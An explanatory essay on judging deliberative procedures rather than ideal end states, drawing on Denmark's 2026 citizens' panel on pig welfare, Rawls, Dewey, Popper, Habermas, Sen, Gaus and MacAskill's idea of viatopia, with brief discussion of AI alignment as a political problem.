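# Judging how groups deliberate and form values, instead of specifying the best end state

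## What it means to judge a procedure and not its end state

Proceduralism is the view that the procedure behind a result can justify that result, wholly or in part. Courts and elections rely on a modest version of this view. People accept a verdict or a government they dislike because of how it came about. A more ambitious version applies to a society's values. People have never agreed on what the best society would look like, and some philosophers, political scientists and AI researchers propose to stop trying to specify it in advance. They would instead design good ways for groups to learn, argue and change what they care about, and judge a group by how well it does those things.

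Denmark's national citizens' panel on animal welfare is a small example. Political scientists call such a body a mini-public, meaning a small group of citizens, usually drawn by stratified lottery, who learn about and discuss a public question. Because Denmark has two pigs per inhabitant, the panel dealt mostly with pigs. *Fewer pigs, more space*, an account by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for citizen participation, reports that 10,012 randomly selected adults were invited in autumn 2025 and 491 expressed interest. A lottery that balanced age, gender and region picked 36 of them, and 31 came regularly. They met five times between January and April 2026, for about 32 hours in all. They heard scientists, pig farmers and animal welfare organisations, and then wrote their recommendations themselves.

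On 2 September 2026 the panel gave parliament eight recommendations containing 33 measures. It recommended that every pig have at least 1.3 square metres indoors and 2.4 outdoors, immediately in new barns and by 2040 in existing ones. It also called for an end to routine tail docking and to the export of live pigs. Exports would end within five years, according to *Borgerpanel vil skære i griseproduktionen og stoppe eksporten inden fem år* (Bønløkke, 2026), a report in the Danish farming press. The measures won 97% approval on average, and no member used the right to publish a dissent.

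The pig industry thinks the answer was wrong. Jeppe Bloch Nielsen, who chairs the pig producers' association, replied in the newspaper that carried Bønløkke's report that EU rules on the free movement of goods do not let Denmark stop the export. Pig exports brought in 36.9 billion kroner in 2025 by the industry's own count, so it matters a good deal whether he is right.

Whether the answer was reached well is a separate question, and people can make progress on it without taking a position on pig farming. Lars Aagaard, who chairs the parliamentary committee, raised both questions. He called some proposals "pretty radical and categorical", which is a complaint about the answer, and said they lacked an assessment of their economic consequences, which is at least partly a complaint about the procedure. The government has since started to fill that gap. Ministeriet for Natur og Dyrevelfærd's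 *Tre eksperter skal klæde grisefireparten på* (2026), a press release of 5 October, names three experts who will set out how various measures would affect business, employment and animal welfare. Their paper will go to a new four-party negotiation on pig farming, months after the citizens' panel ended. In the procedure's favour, Mehr Demokratie quote three researchers who accompanied the panel and found its information balanced. The organisers were less satisfied, and recommend more hours and a broader range of information next time.

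Whether a group deliberated well is a separate question from whether it reached the right conclusion. A Norwegian citizens' panel on farm animals planned to hear from the animal-rights organisation NOAH in one of its sessions, but NOAH cancelled because of illness, and the members heard from a veterinarian, a farmer on the board of the meat producer Nortura, and a sociologist (Ruralis 2024). A vegan and a pig farmer could agree that NOAH's absence was a defect before reading any of the panel's recommendations. A minister deciding alone might choose the right number of square metres for an animal, while a well-run panel might get it wrong.

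### The terms

An end state is a finished condition of society, or a fixed set of values, taken as the goal. A procedure is the set of rules and practices by which a group gathers information, exchanges reasons, revises its views and reaches a result. In the Danish case, the procedure covers the lottery, the list of speakers, the 32 hours and the final vote. Deliberation, in which people exchange and weigh reasons before they decide, is one thing that can happen inside a procedure. Others are bargaining, as when the pig farmers might have offered to accept larger pens in return for a subsidy, and counting, as when the 31 might simply have voted on the first morning.

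Value formation is the way people and groups come to hold, revise or drop the values by which they choose. It is easy to confuse with learning facts. In 2025 the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA), a British charity, convened 44 members of the public to discuss the future of animal welfare. The RSPCA's *The people of the UK have spoken* reports that they were shocked by the facts independent experts presented. Someone who learns how farmers house sows has changed a belief, while someone who comes to think that a pig's wish to root in straw counts against the price of bacon has changed a value, or perhaps discovered one they already held. The two changes are hard to tell apart from the outside because both people now vote for larger pens. It also matters who arranged the lesson, and Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation exercises, lists the charity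 as both organiser and funder.

In practice, a deliberative procedure can also be combined with a fixed end state. Climate Assembly UK brought together 108 randomly selected people to recommend how Britain should reach net-zero emissions by 2050. That target was already law, as *Evaluation of CAUK* notes, so the assembly deliberated about how to reach an end state that others had chosen. The Danish panel was less constrained and questioned whether the country should be a major pig exporter at all. The four-party negotiation that follows will have less room, because its brief is to secure both better welfare and a strong pig industry.

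### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

The philosopher John Rawls set out the usual way of sorting procedures in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked whether there is an independent standard, meaning a way to judge if a result is right regardless of how people reached it, and whether some procedure is sure to produce a result that meets it.

If several people want to share a cake and equal slices are fair, they can have one person cut it and take the last slice. He will cut as evenly as he can, because the others will take any larger slices first. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice. People know what a fair result is before the cake is cut, and the rule produces it. The University of Groningen lecture slide *Rawls on procedures* uses a good scale in place of the cutting rule. This makes the structure easier to see, because a scale can check whether the slices are equal however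 they were cut.

A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is clear: the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee this, so a court can follow all its rules and still send an innocent person to prison.

Rawls's third case, a series of fair bets, is an example of pure procedural justice. No distribution of the money is the right one beforehand. Whatever the players hold after the last bet is fair, provided that they joined freely, the odds favoured nobody and no one cheated. But the players must actually make the bets. A distribution is not fair merely because fair gambling might have produced it.

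A procedure for forming values can't be perfect, since nobody has a scale for values, but there is a real case for calling it pure. If the only thing that settles how much space people owe a pig is what they come to accept under fair conditions, then 1.3 square metres is like the gamblers' winnings, and an evaluator only needs to check that the panel was fair.

But this reading fits badly with what such panels do. Gamblers have no reason to consult experts about who ought to win. The Danish members spent much of their time listening to people who knew more than they did, which only makes sense if they thought they could get the answer wrong. The gamblers had also agreed to play, and each bears his own losses, whereas a bad judgement by the 31 Danish members could harm farmers and pigs who had not agreed to take that risk.

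So the trial looks like the closer model, with one large difference. DNA tests sometimes show who committed a murder, and courts can learn from those cases which of their practices tend to convict the innocent. No later discovery will reveal the correct number of square metres. Parts of the question can be answered. A court can rule on whether an export stop is lawful, and economists can estimate what it would cost. But there is no answer anyone can consult on how much a pig's comfort should weigh against a farmer's living.

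A procedure for forming values is probably best understood as imperfect, meaning that there is an independent standard for its results, but one that is partly out of reach. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can accept this too, because a group can be misinformed or inconsistent by its own standards. If the procedure were instead purely procedural, its fairness would be enough to make the result right. On the imperfect reading, the quality of the procedure is evidence about the result, sometimes the best available, and a fair procedure that reliably led people to wrong results would be a bad one. Epistemic proceduralism, the view that a procedure's authority rests partly on its tendency to get things right, builds on the imperfect reading.

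### Dewey, Popper and Habermas

Long before citizens' panels, the American pragmatist John Dewey questioned fixed goals in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920). He gave the example of a man who pursues health as a goal separate from the rest of his life and becomes a hypochondriac, or an athlete so one-sided that his training damages his heart. The man needs to live healthily in whatever he is doing, which requires different things in different situations. Dewey thought all goods were like this. Each situation has its own particular defect, the good consists in repairing it, and any general aim is a working hypothesis that people should hold only until they see the results. He wrote that "growth itself is the only moral 'end'", and he would therefore judge a person or a group by the direction in which they are moving.

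Dewey applied the same thought to institutions. He would ask what sort of people a law or a school produces, whether it releases their capacities and in how many of them, and whether it awakens curiosity or blunts it. An evaluator following Dewey would focus less on the Danish panel's eight recommendations than on whether its 31 members left better able to think about the next problem. One member, a retired teacher, said the panel had given its members greater understanding.

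One objection to using growth as the standard is that burglars can grow too, in skill and in nerve. Dewey answered in *Experience and Education* (1938) that growth counts only if it leads to more growth and does not close off other kinds. This mostly meets the objection, but it gives no way to compare two directions that both keep a society learning. That comparison seems to need a further standard.

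Karl Popper came to a similar position because he worried about error. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasted two ways of reforming a society. The utopian engineer draws up the ideal state and then works out the steps towards it. The piecemeal engineer looks for the worst present evils and changes one institution at a time, such as by setting up unemployment insurance or a court of arbitration. Popper preferred the second for several reasons. No rational method settles which ideal is right, so people who disagree about the blueprint are likely to end up using force. Carrying out the blueprint also takes so long that the people who finish may no longer want what the people who began it wanted. And if a government changes everything at once, nobody can learn from the mistakes, because nobody can tell which change did the harm.

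Piecemeal reform also has a weakness, because some evils are connected and hard to fix separately. Since 2023 Denmark has exported more piglets than it has slaughtered finishing pigs, mainly to farms in Germany and Poland. A stricter rule for Danish barns alone might move more of the fattening across the border. This probably helps to explain why the panel proposed more than barn rules, and why its proposals struck Aagaard as radical.

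Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher and sociologist, offered a test that one could apply to a single norm, which neither Dewey nor Popper had done. Under his discourse principle, as stated in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a norm is valid if and only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. Rational discourse here means a discussion that anyone able to speak may join. Participants may question any claim and introduce claims, wishes and needs of their own, and no one holds back under pressure, so that people are persuaded only by the better argument.

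Habermas therefore fits oddly into Rawls's scheme. The ideal discussion is close to a pure procedure, since nothing outside it fixes which norms are valid. Any real discussion is then an imperfect attempt to find out what the ideal one would accept. Rawls's gamblers have to actually place their bets, while Habermas's test is about what people could agree to, even if they never do, so 31 people in 32 hours can at most provide evidence about that agreement. Animals are a harder case, because a norm about pigs affects pigs, and they cannot take part in any discourse, even an ideal one. According to Ruralis, the Norwegian panel wrote into its principles that animal welfare means welfare from the animal's perspective. That is a decent answer, but humans still have to say what that perspective is.

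### Validity and reliability

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (2025) describes a panel of 13 independent animal scientists who scored farm policies from 0, extreme suffering, to 100, the highest welfare achievable. To test the reliability of their scores, one would ask the same scientists again some months later, or ask 13 others. Citizens' panels can be tested the same way. The 97% approval in Denmark came from 31 people who had heard the same speakers and had been talking to each other since January, so it is not agreement between 31 separate readings. They were also exposed to events outside the meetings. By late March, an election campaign had put pork production under heavy political and social pressure, according to the trade site 3tres3's *Denmark* (2026). Germany's citizens'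 assembly on nutrition reached different recommendations, published by the Bundestag, which include an earmarked tax on animal products to pay for better husbandry. Because that assembly was in another country and had a broader question, the difference does not show that the Danish result was a fluke, and only a second Danish panel with the same brief could test that.

A measure is valid if it captures what it claims to capture. A reliable measure can be badly invalid, just as a clock that always runs ten minutes fast is consistently wrong. The 13 scientists had to combine many scores into one number, and they used weights that generally counted low scores more heavily. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pig scores 20 for comfort and 80 for health. A plain average gives 50, while a rule that puts 70% of the weight on the lower score gives 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38. Which number is used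 as the pig's welfare score depends on the panel's judgement of how much misery in one respect should count against comfort in another. That judgement may well be good, but nothing outside the panel confirms it.

Most measures can be tested against a known answer, as when the maker of a thermometer tests it in melting ice. Values have no agreed answers, so an evaluator cannot mark the conclusions of a hundred panels right or wrong and see which features went with the right ones. She can still make weaker checks, such as comparing the factual claims that members relied on with the best available evidence. She can also try a measure on procedures with a known defect. If a score for balance is just as high when one side's speaker is missing, it is not measuring balance. Two measures intended to capture the same thing should also at least roughly agree. Passing all these checks does not prove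 a measure valid, but failing any of them is informative.

### The order of the work

An evaluator first decides whether to judge the procedure at all. If the goal is already settled and checkable, like net zero by 2050, it makes sense to ask whether the recommendations would achieve it. If not, it may be better to judge the procedure, or something between the procedure and the end state, such as what the philosopher William MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of society from which many good futures remain within reach. The evaluator then chooses a standard, because a fair panel may still be bad at finding things out. The detailed description of the procedure comes after this choice, since the standard determines which details matter, such as who was invited, who spoke, what the briefing left out and what the final vote could change. Measurement comes next, and the last step is to test the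 verdict by asking whether it would hold with different members, a different order of speakers or a different evaluator.

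## Deciding whether to judge the procedure or the destination

People who describe a perfect society in detail tend to describe something their descendants would hate. The rulers of Plato's ideal city censor the poets and rig a lottery to decide who has children with whom. The citizens of Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) keep slaves in gold chains. In *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill of Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that each generation was confident about its ideal and wrong in ways that later people found obvious, so the present generation should expect the same. The blog essay *For A Deep Reflection* similarly argues that people who settled other planets a few centuries ago might have taken slavery with them, and that people who left today might take factory farms.

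This argument works only if later generations are right about earlier ones, rather than merely disagreeing with them. Even if values drifted at random, every generation would dislike its ancestors' ideals, because it would judge them by its own. The end of slavery doesn't look like drift, since enslaved people had objected all along and others slowly began to listen. Other changes are harder to classify. The historical record also counts somewhat against procedures, because people once trusted trial by ordeal.

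A separate argument is that people who want different things may still agree on a fair way to settle what to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this to AI alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel thinks alignment is a political problem rather than a search for the true moral theory to build into machines. Because people hold different moral beliefs and will continue to, theorists should look for principles that everyone could endorse on reflection. Even someone who had found the true theory would risk dominating everyone else by imposing it on them through a powerful technology.

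Gabriel considers several ways to find such principles. Theorists could look for values that different traditions already share, perhaps in human rights. They could ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, Rawls's device of choosing principles without knowing one's place in society. Or they could combine everybody's views with a voting rule. These methods can give different answers, and people who disagree about ends often disagree about which method to use. For example, someone who thinks pigs have rights may want the veil to hide whether one is a human or a pig, while a pig farmer probably won't. But people usually agree on rules more easily than on results, because they can accept a rule without knowing whom it will favour next time. This advantage shrinks once people can predict the result, which is a good reason to fix a panel's rules before its members have heard any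 evidence.

The third argument is that a procedure, unlike a fixed goal, can correct errors. In 427 BC the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a city that had revolted, and sent a ship with the order. The next day the citizens had second thoughts, reopened the debate and narrowly reversed the vote. A second ship arrived just in time to prevent the massacre. Nothing would have prompted an official told only to punish Mytilene to reconsider.

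Eleven years later the Athenians killed the men of Melos, and this time they sent no second ship to stop it. Correction only works if somebody notices the error, has the power to act on it, and does so before the damage is permanent. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a collection of passages, describes this problem in terms of option value, the value of leaving a choice open for later. If the people who inherit the choice have bad values, they will choose worse than we would have, so keeping the option open is least useful where it matters most. When judging whether a procedure can correct its errors, an evaluator therefore has to ask who would call a second vote, as well as whether the rules allow one.

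The arguments from past error and error correction give reasons to think that good procedures lead to better results. Gabriel's argument would apply even if they didn't, because it is about what people owe those who disagree with them.

### Cotton-Barratt's good reflective governance

In *Reflection as a strategic goal*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who works on humanity's long-term prospects, advises that it is often better to think about which processes should determine how the world is than to think directly about how the world should be.

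He begins with a guess about possible futures. Humanity might die out, leaving a future worth roughly nothing. It might reach a great future, and he thinks the great futures are all about equally good and much better than almost anything else. There is a small chance of a hellish future. Merely fine or somewhat bad futures are also reasonably likely, but they add or subtract little by comparison. So someone who wants to raise the expected value of the future (the sum of each possibility's value times its probability) should mostly care about reaching the great futures and avoiding the hellish ones.

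A great future takes many correct decisions, and almost nobody would get them all right by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 20 independent decisions. Someone who tosses a coin for each gets all 20 right about once in a million tries. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets them all right in 12% of tries, and someone who is right 99% of the time does so in 82%. So if we learned that the future had turned out great, we should infer that some process had been making good decisions systematically. Cotton-Barratt thinks the chance of setting up such a process is far from negligible, which makes it worth aiming for.

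This argument depends mostly on the premise that nearly all the decisions have to be right. If each correct decision added a twentieth of the value, the coin-tosser would get half of it on average, and a good process would be worth at most twice as much as tossing coins. MacAskill has argued for something close to the original premise. According to Brobin's *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (2026), MacAskill argues in "No Easy Eutopia" that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target.

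Cotton-Barratt puts the limit of ordinary planning at perhaps 20 years, and thinks it is hard to foresee much beyond a thousand years, or possibly far less. Most effects of present actions will have faded by the distant future, but people can still affect it through states that persist once the world enters them. Extinction is the obvious example, and it explains the appeal of maxipok, the principle that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome by avoiding existential catastrophe.

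Cotton-Barratt thinks there is another such state, which he calls good reflective governance. People who decide well will want their successors to decide at least as well, and they will watch for traps that could destroy this ability. So a good enough process, from a good enough starting point, might sustain itself and eventually reach something great. He compares this to a basin of attraction, a set of conditions from which a system moves towards the same stable state. In 2025 he restated the idea in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* as a race to put a good process in charge before a bad one takes over.

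Cotton-Barratt has serious doubts about his own argument. Bad processes can sustain themselves too. A thoughtful dictator might reflect carefully for centuries, starting from values that left out something important, and nobody would be able to correct him. It is also unclear which ingredients a good process needs. Cotton-Barratt worries more about leaving something out than about including too much, since good reflection can discard what it doesn't need, but he concedes that some ingredients might corrupt the reflection. He also mostly accepts that good processes would converge on similar moral conclusions. The argument needs only the weaker claim that we can't now say which of several adequate processes would do better. Someone who thinks adequate processes would end up far apart, and already has views about where they should end up, has less reason to accept the argument.

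The essay *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a more basic worry, that the people involved aren't capable of reflecting well. It lists flaws that more thinking time might not fix, including poor philosophical ability, overconfidence about that ability, status-seeking, and a weakness for plausible arguments. If this is right, giving the same people more time may just produce more elaborate mistakes.

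Because of these doubts, Cotton-Barratt doesn't recommend committing to any particular process yet. He would rather strengthen things that make a good one more likely, such as truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity. His follow-up, *AI strategy given the need for good reflection*, adds AI tools for negotiation and for spotting wise actions. He also considers building AI systems that use their own moral reflection to aim directly at the good, but he finds this frightening because it might not fail gracefully. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for Forethought that argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs that revise their values in response to moral arguments. That might satisfy someone who only wants the process to be accurate, but Gabriel would presumably ask who had agreed to it.

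### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes aiming for an intermediate stage he calls viatopia, in which society is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life can still see the point of a good education. One candidate for a viatopia is the long reflection, a proposed period of safety in which humanity would debate what to do with its future.

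A footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives the exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today, and the probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth nothing has an expected value of 0.6 × 90 = 54, so it qualifies. If the 40% is instead split between a 30% chance of a future worth nothing and a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −100, the expected value falls to 54 − 10 = 44, which is below the threshold of 50.

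Under the formal test, a society counts as a viatopia because of where it is likely to end up. The test still leaves room for judging procedures, because MacAskill counts a society's whole history as its outcome. Someone who thinks a future is spoiled if a benevolent dictator seized power to bring it about can rate that history as far from the best. Nobody can calculate where a society is likely to end up, so in practice an evaluator would have to work from signs that it is on track.

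MacAskill offers two provisional lists of such signs. The first extends Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things like health and freedom of thought that rational people want whatever else they want. Societal primary goods would be useful to a society whatever future its people are aiming for. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

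The second list is about how a society should steer. It should keep a wide range of futures open, motivate and help people to reflect on their values, and arrange public deliberation so that better arguments win over time. Its decision procedures should help people get what they value. All of this should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which has the bad record already described, and with protopianism, the futurist Kevin Kelly's name for piecemeal reform of the kind Popper recommended. He sees a lot in protopianism's favour, but thinks it gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, as he expects them to with superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain). For example, someone has to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom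 and coordination.

One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* pointed out that protopians plausibly want abundance and low catastrophic risk too, and asked where the two approaches would recommend different actions. MacAskill's question about the speed of AI is only a partial answer, because he doesn't say which option a viatopian should take. A clearer case might be a constitutional ban on factory farming that no later parliament could amend. A protopian who considers factory farming the worst present evil could welcome the ban, but a viatopian would have to hesitate because it couldn't be amended, however much she disliked factory farming.

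The two steering aims of keeping futures open and making the structure hard to overturn are also in tension. Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, summarises MacAskill's answer as following the American Constitutional Convention and locking in a way of deliberating rather than an outcome. But the Convention also wrote an outcome into its rules for change. Article V of the American constitution, which sets out how to amend it, barred any amendment that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808. Designers of a new procedure could do the same without noticing.

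In the interview, MacAskill favours spreading power widely, even though some people who worry about existential risk would prefer a few strong actors. He thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflecting, and that people with total power reflect less because nobody of equal standing argues with them. An evaluator can apply this last point by checking who in a procedure can contradict whom.

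MacAskill promised later essays on what a viatopia would concretely look like. By late April 2026 he had written on related subjects, including world government and an international project to build advanced AI, but none of the later titles listed on his Forethought page, *William MacAskill*, contains the word "viatopia".

### Procedures need some view of results

The most obvious objection to judging the procedure is that nobody can choose one without some idea of what good results look like. For example, one commenter in the forum discussion of viatopia proposed markets as the right procedure. He argued that if governments prevented monopoly and taxed harmful side effects, the good future would emerge without anybody designing it. He cited the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, which he took to show that markets without failures maximise social welfare.

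Another commenter replied that the theorems don't show this. The first theorem is that such markets reach a Pareto-efficient result, one where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. A world in which one person has everything and 8 billion live in misery can be Pareto-efficient. The second theorem is that markets can reach any efficient result, including the best one, after a suitable transfer of wealth, but the transfer may be the main reason the result is good. The first commenter accepted this and said that redistribution was part of his plan. But to decide how much to redistribute, he needs a view about which distributions are good.

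A defender of procedures can reply that this requires much less than a description of utopia. One can reject misery for 8 billion people without knowing what the best society would be, just as a court can rule out torture as a method of interrogation without a complete theory of justice. MacAskill's societal primary goods are meant to assume as little as possible about what is good. They may still assume too much, because someone who thinks a good society is small, pious and technologically simple has little use for ever greater technological capability. So an evaluator can't be neutral between all conceptions of the good, and she should say which results she has ruled out in advance. Whether this makes the exercise circular depends on the standard she chooses.

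### Urgent wrongs

Other critics would say that talk about procedures gets in the way of fixing known wrongs. An EU directive of 2008 already forbids routine tail docking, yet most Danish pigs still lose part of their tails. Denmark's citizens' panel called for an end to the practice, but its five meetings weren't needed to show that farmers should obey the law. Spending a year assessing how well the panel deliberated on this point would waste time while pigs were still being docked. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) similarly criticized MacAskill's earlier book as cavalier about injustice. That criticism predates viatopia, but a framework that ranks societies by their distant prospects may well attract it too.

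The critics are right about wrongs that nearly everyone recognises, but the list of those is short. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests starting with changes that nearly everyone agrees are not unethical, and names ending poverty, reversing climate change, and replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes just as good. In a footnote, the commenter questions whether the meat example qualifies. Many of the worst wrongs in history also didn't seem wrong to those in power at the time, and the victims needed some procedure that forced others to hear them.

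Delay has another drawback, even where nobody agrees yet. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objects that each step of reasoning may contain an error, so people who reason for a long time without trying anything are likely to end up badly wrong, in morality as elsewhere. The reader would therefore reflect and act at the same time. This is a good argument against long pauses for thought, but a weaker one against judging procedures, because trying things and seeing what happens is also a procedure.

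### Sen's comparisons

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues that choosing between feasible options requires neither an account of the perfectly just society nor a set of perfect institutions. People can work out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Denali without knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world. Knowing the ideal wouldn't settle such choices either. A person who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture contains more of what she likes best. Similarly, a society that resembles the ideal in more respects may be worse than one that resembles it in fewer.

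Sen doesn't need a complete ranking either. Suppose three people with different values rank four policies on pig farming: larger pens with compensation for farmers (A), larger pens without it (B), a voluntary welfare label (C), and no change (D).

| Person | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | A | C | D |
| Third | A | C | B | D |

In these invented rankings, all three people agree on four of the six pairs of policies. They prefer A to C, and they prefer A, B and C to doing nothing (D). They disagree about A against B and about B against C. So they can already reject C and D, even though they haven't agreed on the best policy. Sen thinks much real progress happens this way, and that people who fought to abolish slavery didn't need to agree on what a perfectly just society would be.

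This is a strong case against waiting for an ideal procedure, but a weaker one against judging procedures at all. Somebody has to choose the four policies on the list, and this list leaves out an export ban. The rankings may also rest on mistakes about what larger pens cost. Sen relies on public reasoning to deal with both problems, and wants it to include views from elsewhere so that a group doesn't just confirm its local prejudices. He also thinks we should consider how an outcome came about when we assess it. An evaluator who follows Sen can therefore compare procedures as she compares policies. She can ask whether this panel would have been better with NOAH than without it, even if she doesn't know what the ideal panel looks like.

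### Gaus on ideals and the open society

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus agreed with Sen that ideals can mislead, but thought Sen's remedy worked only under certain conditions. In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), he pictures possible societies as places in a landscape, where height stands for justice and neighbouring places have similar institutions. If the land slopes steadily up to a single peak, Sen's remedy works, because people who keep choosing the better of the nearby options will reach the most just society without knowing beforehand what it looks like.

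But institutions interact, so a reform that helps in one setting may do harm in another, and the landscape probably has many peaks and valleys. Here is a small one, with invented scores:

| Society | 1 (present) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 50 | 58 | 63 | 55 | 40 | 60 | 90 |

People who improve things step by step will go from 50 to 63 and stop, because every neighbour of society 3 is worse. To reach 90 they would have to pass through 40. Only someone who knows about society 7 has a reason to do that, and this looks like an argument for having an ideal.

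Gaus answers that nobody knows much about society 7. Our evidence is about societies like our own, and predictions get worse the more a society differs from ours. Suppose that society 7 has a probability *p* of being worth 90 and is otherwise worth 30. It then beats the safe 63 only if 90*p* + 30(1 − *p*) is more than 63, so *p* must exceed 0.55. That is a lot of confidence to have in a society nobody has seen, and the calculation leaves out the suffering on the way through society 5. People who pursue the ideal anyway give up fairly certain improvements for very uncertain ones, which is the tyranny in Gaus's title.

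People with different moral outlooks also see different landscapes. They notice different features of a society and disagree about where the peaks are. These differences help a society explore, since one group may find a route that another has overlooked, but they prevent the whole society from agreeing on one destination. So Gaus proposes an open society, in which people share a framework of public rules that each can accept from their own point of view, even if nobody thinks it the best possible. Within that framework, they look for better ways to live and learn from each other's attempts. In *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), he went further and doubted that anyone can steer a large and complex society towards goals. If he is right, MacAskill's picture of a society that steers itself to a near-best future is unrealistic.

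MacAskill comes closer to Gaus when he names Robert Nozick's meta-utopia, in which communities pursue different ideals and people are free to leave, as one possible viatopia. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, examines how such an arrangement could fail. One culture might spread until it had replaced all the others. Or communities might seal their borders to prevent this, and then people born in a bad one could never leave. Both failures would be possible in Gaus's open society too, and an evaluator could look for early signs of them by checking how hard it is to leave a community and whether ideas still pass between communities.

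The open society also doesn't help much with decisions that bind everyone. Danish barn rules apply to all Danish pig farmers, whichever community they identify with, and all countries share the same climate. People need a common procedure for such decisions, though Gaus gives a good reason to keep them few.

### When each is the better guide

Judging by the destination makes most sense when people have agreed on it, can tell whether they have reached it, and have little reason to think they will regret it. Net-zero emissions by 2050 comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, as does an end to routine tail docking, which an inspector can check by counting docked tails. If routine docking continued, even a good discussion would have failed by this standard.

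Sen's comparisons are the better guide when there are a few feasible options and people with different values agree that some of them are better than the present state. They also suit urgent cases, because a partial ranking is often available long before a complete one. They are less reliable when the best option is far from the present state, or when whoever listed the options had an interest in leaving some out.

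Judging the procedure makes the most sense when people disagree about the goal or expect to learn something that could change it. One such question is how much a pig's comfort should weigh against a farmer's living. The procedure matters even more if the same body will decide many future questions, because a flaw in how it decides will affect all of them. If a decision is also hard to reverse, the procedure deserves scrutiny beforehand, because a bad result may not be fixable later.

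Some results should count against a procedure no matter how well it scores. If a balanced and courteous panel recommended starving the pigs, it would be sensible to conclude that something had gone wrong, perhaps in a part of the procedure that nobody had thought to examine. This check is only safe for results that people with very different outlooks reject. An evaluator who uses it whenever a panel disagrees with her is back to judging the destination, by her own view of where the panel should have ended up.

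Most real cases call for judging both the procedure and the destination. The forum writer Charbel Raphael would combine local experiments and a budget for the most pressing problems with viatopia as a shared orientation, and suspects that no single framework is best. The Danish recommendations are similarly mixed. Parliament can enforce the ban on routine tail docking now and compare a few pen sizes by cost and welfare. But to decide whether Denmark should be a major pig exporter at all, it has to decide how much weight to give the judgement of 31 citizens, and that depends on how they reached it.

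## Choosing the standard a procedure must meet

An observer could judge the Danish panel by whether its 31 members had an equal say, whether panels like it tend to get things right, whether anyone would notice and repair a mistake in the recommendations, or whether the people who have to live with them could accept them. A procedure can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A committee of veterinarians probably knows more about tail docking than the panel did, but few people would think it fair for the committee to decide what Danes may farm.

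Most philosophers who debate these standards ask when a democratic decision is legitimate, meaning that the state may enforce it and citizens have a moral reason to comply. A citizens' panel only gives advice, but a parliament deciding how much weight to give that advice faces much the same question.

### Fairness to participants

On the simplest standard, a decision is legitimate because a fair procedure, such as majority rule, produced it. David Estlund, a political philosopher, calls this fair proceduralism and names Thomas Christiano and Stuart Hampshire among its defenders. This standard is attractive when people disagree about what is good, because the group can decide without first settling that disagreement.

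Estlund (1997), in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, objects that flipping a coin is also fair. If a panel is split between two pen sizes, a coin flip gives neither side an advantage, but most people would think it a bad way to decide and would feel little obligation to obey the result. So anyone who prefers a vote to a coin flip must value something besides fairness, and Estlund thinks this is the vote's tendency to produce better decisions.

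One reply is that a vote, unlike a coin flip, tends to select what most people think best. Estlund answers a version of this by imagining that the members deliberate and then choose at random among the options that at least one of them still supports. Somebody will have wanted the result, and no view suffers for being unpopular, so this procedure looks even fairer than voting. A defender of voting can insist that the number of supporters matters in itself, which seems right when friends are choosing a restaurant. But when people are giving moral judgements rather than preferences, it is hard to see why anyone should count the judgements unless the count is evidence of which answer is right.

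Pure fairness is also hard to reconcile with persuasion by good arguments. If every member should have equal influence over the result, a member who persuades ten others has taken more than her share, even though deliberation exists to allow such persuasion. Some theorists therefore say that a good procedure recognises good reasons, but they don't claim that its results tend to be right. Estlund thinks this position is unstable. If the procedure picks out the better reasons, they must be better by some standard that doesn't come from the procedure, and results that reflect them will tend to meet that standard too.

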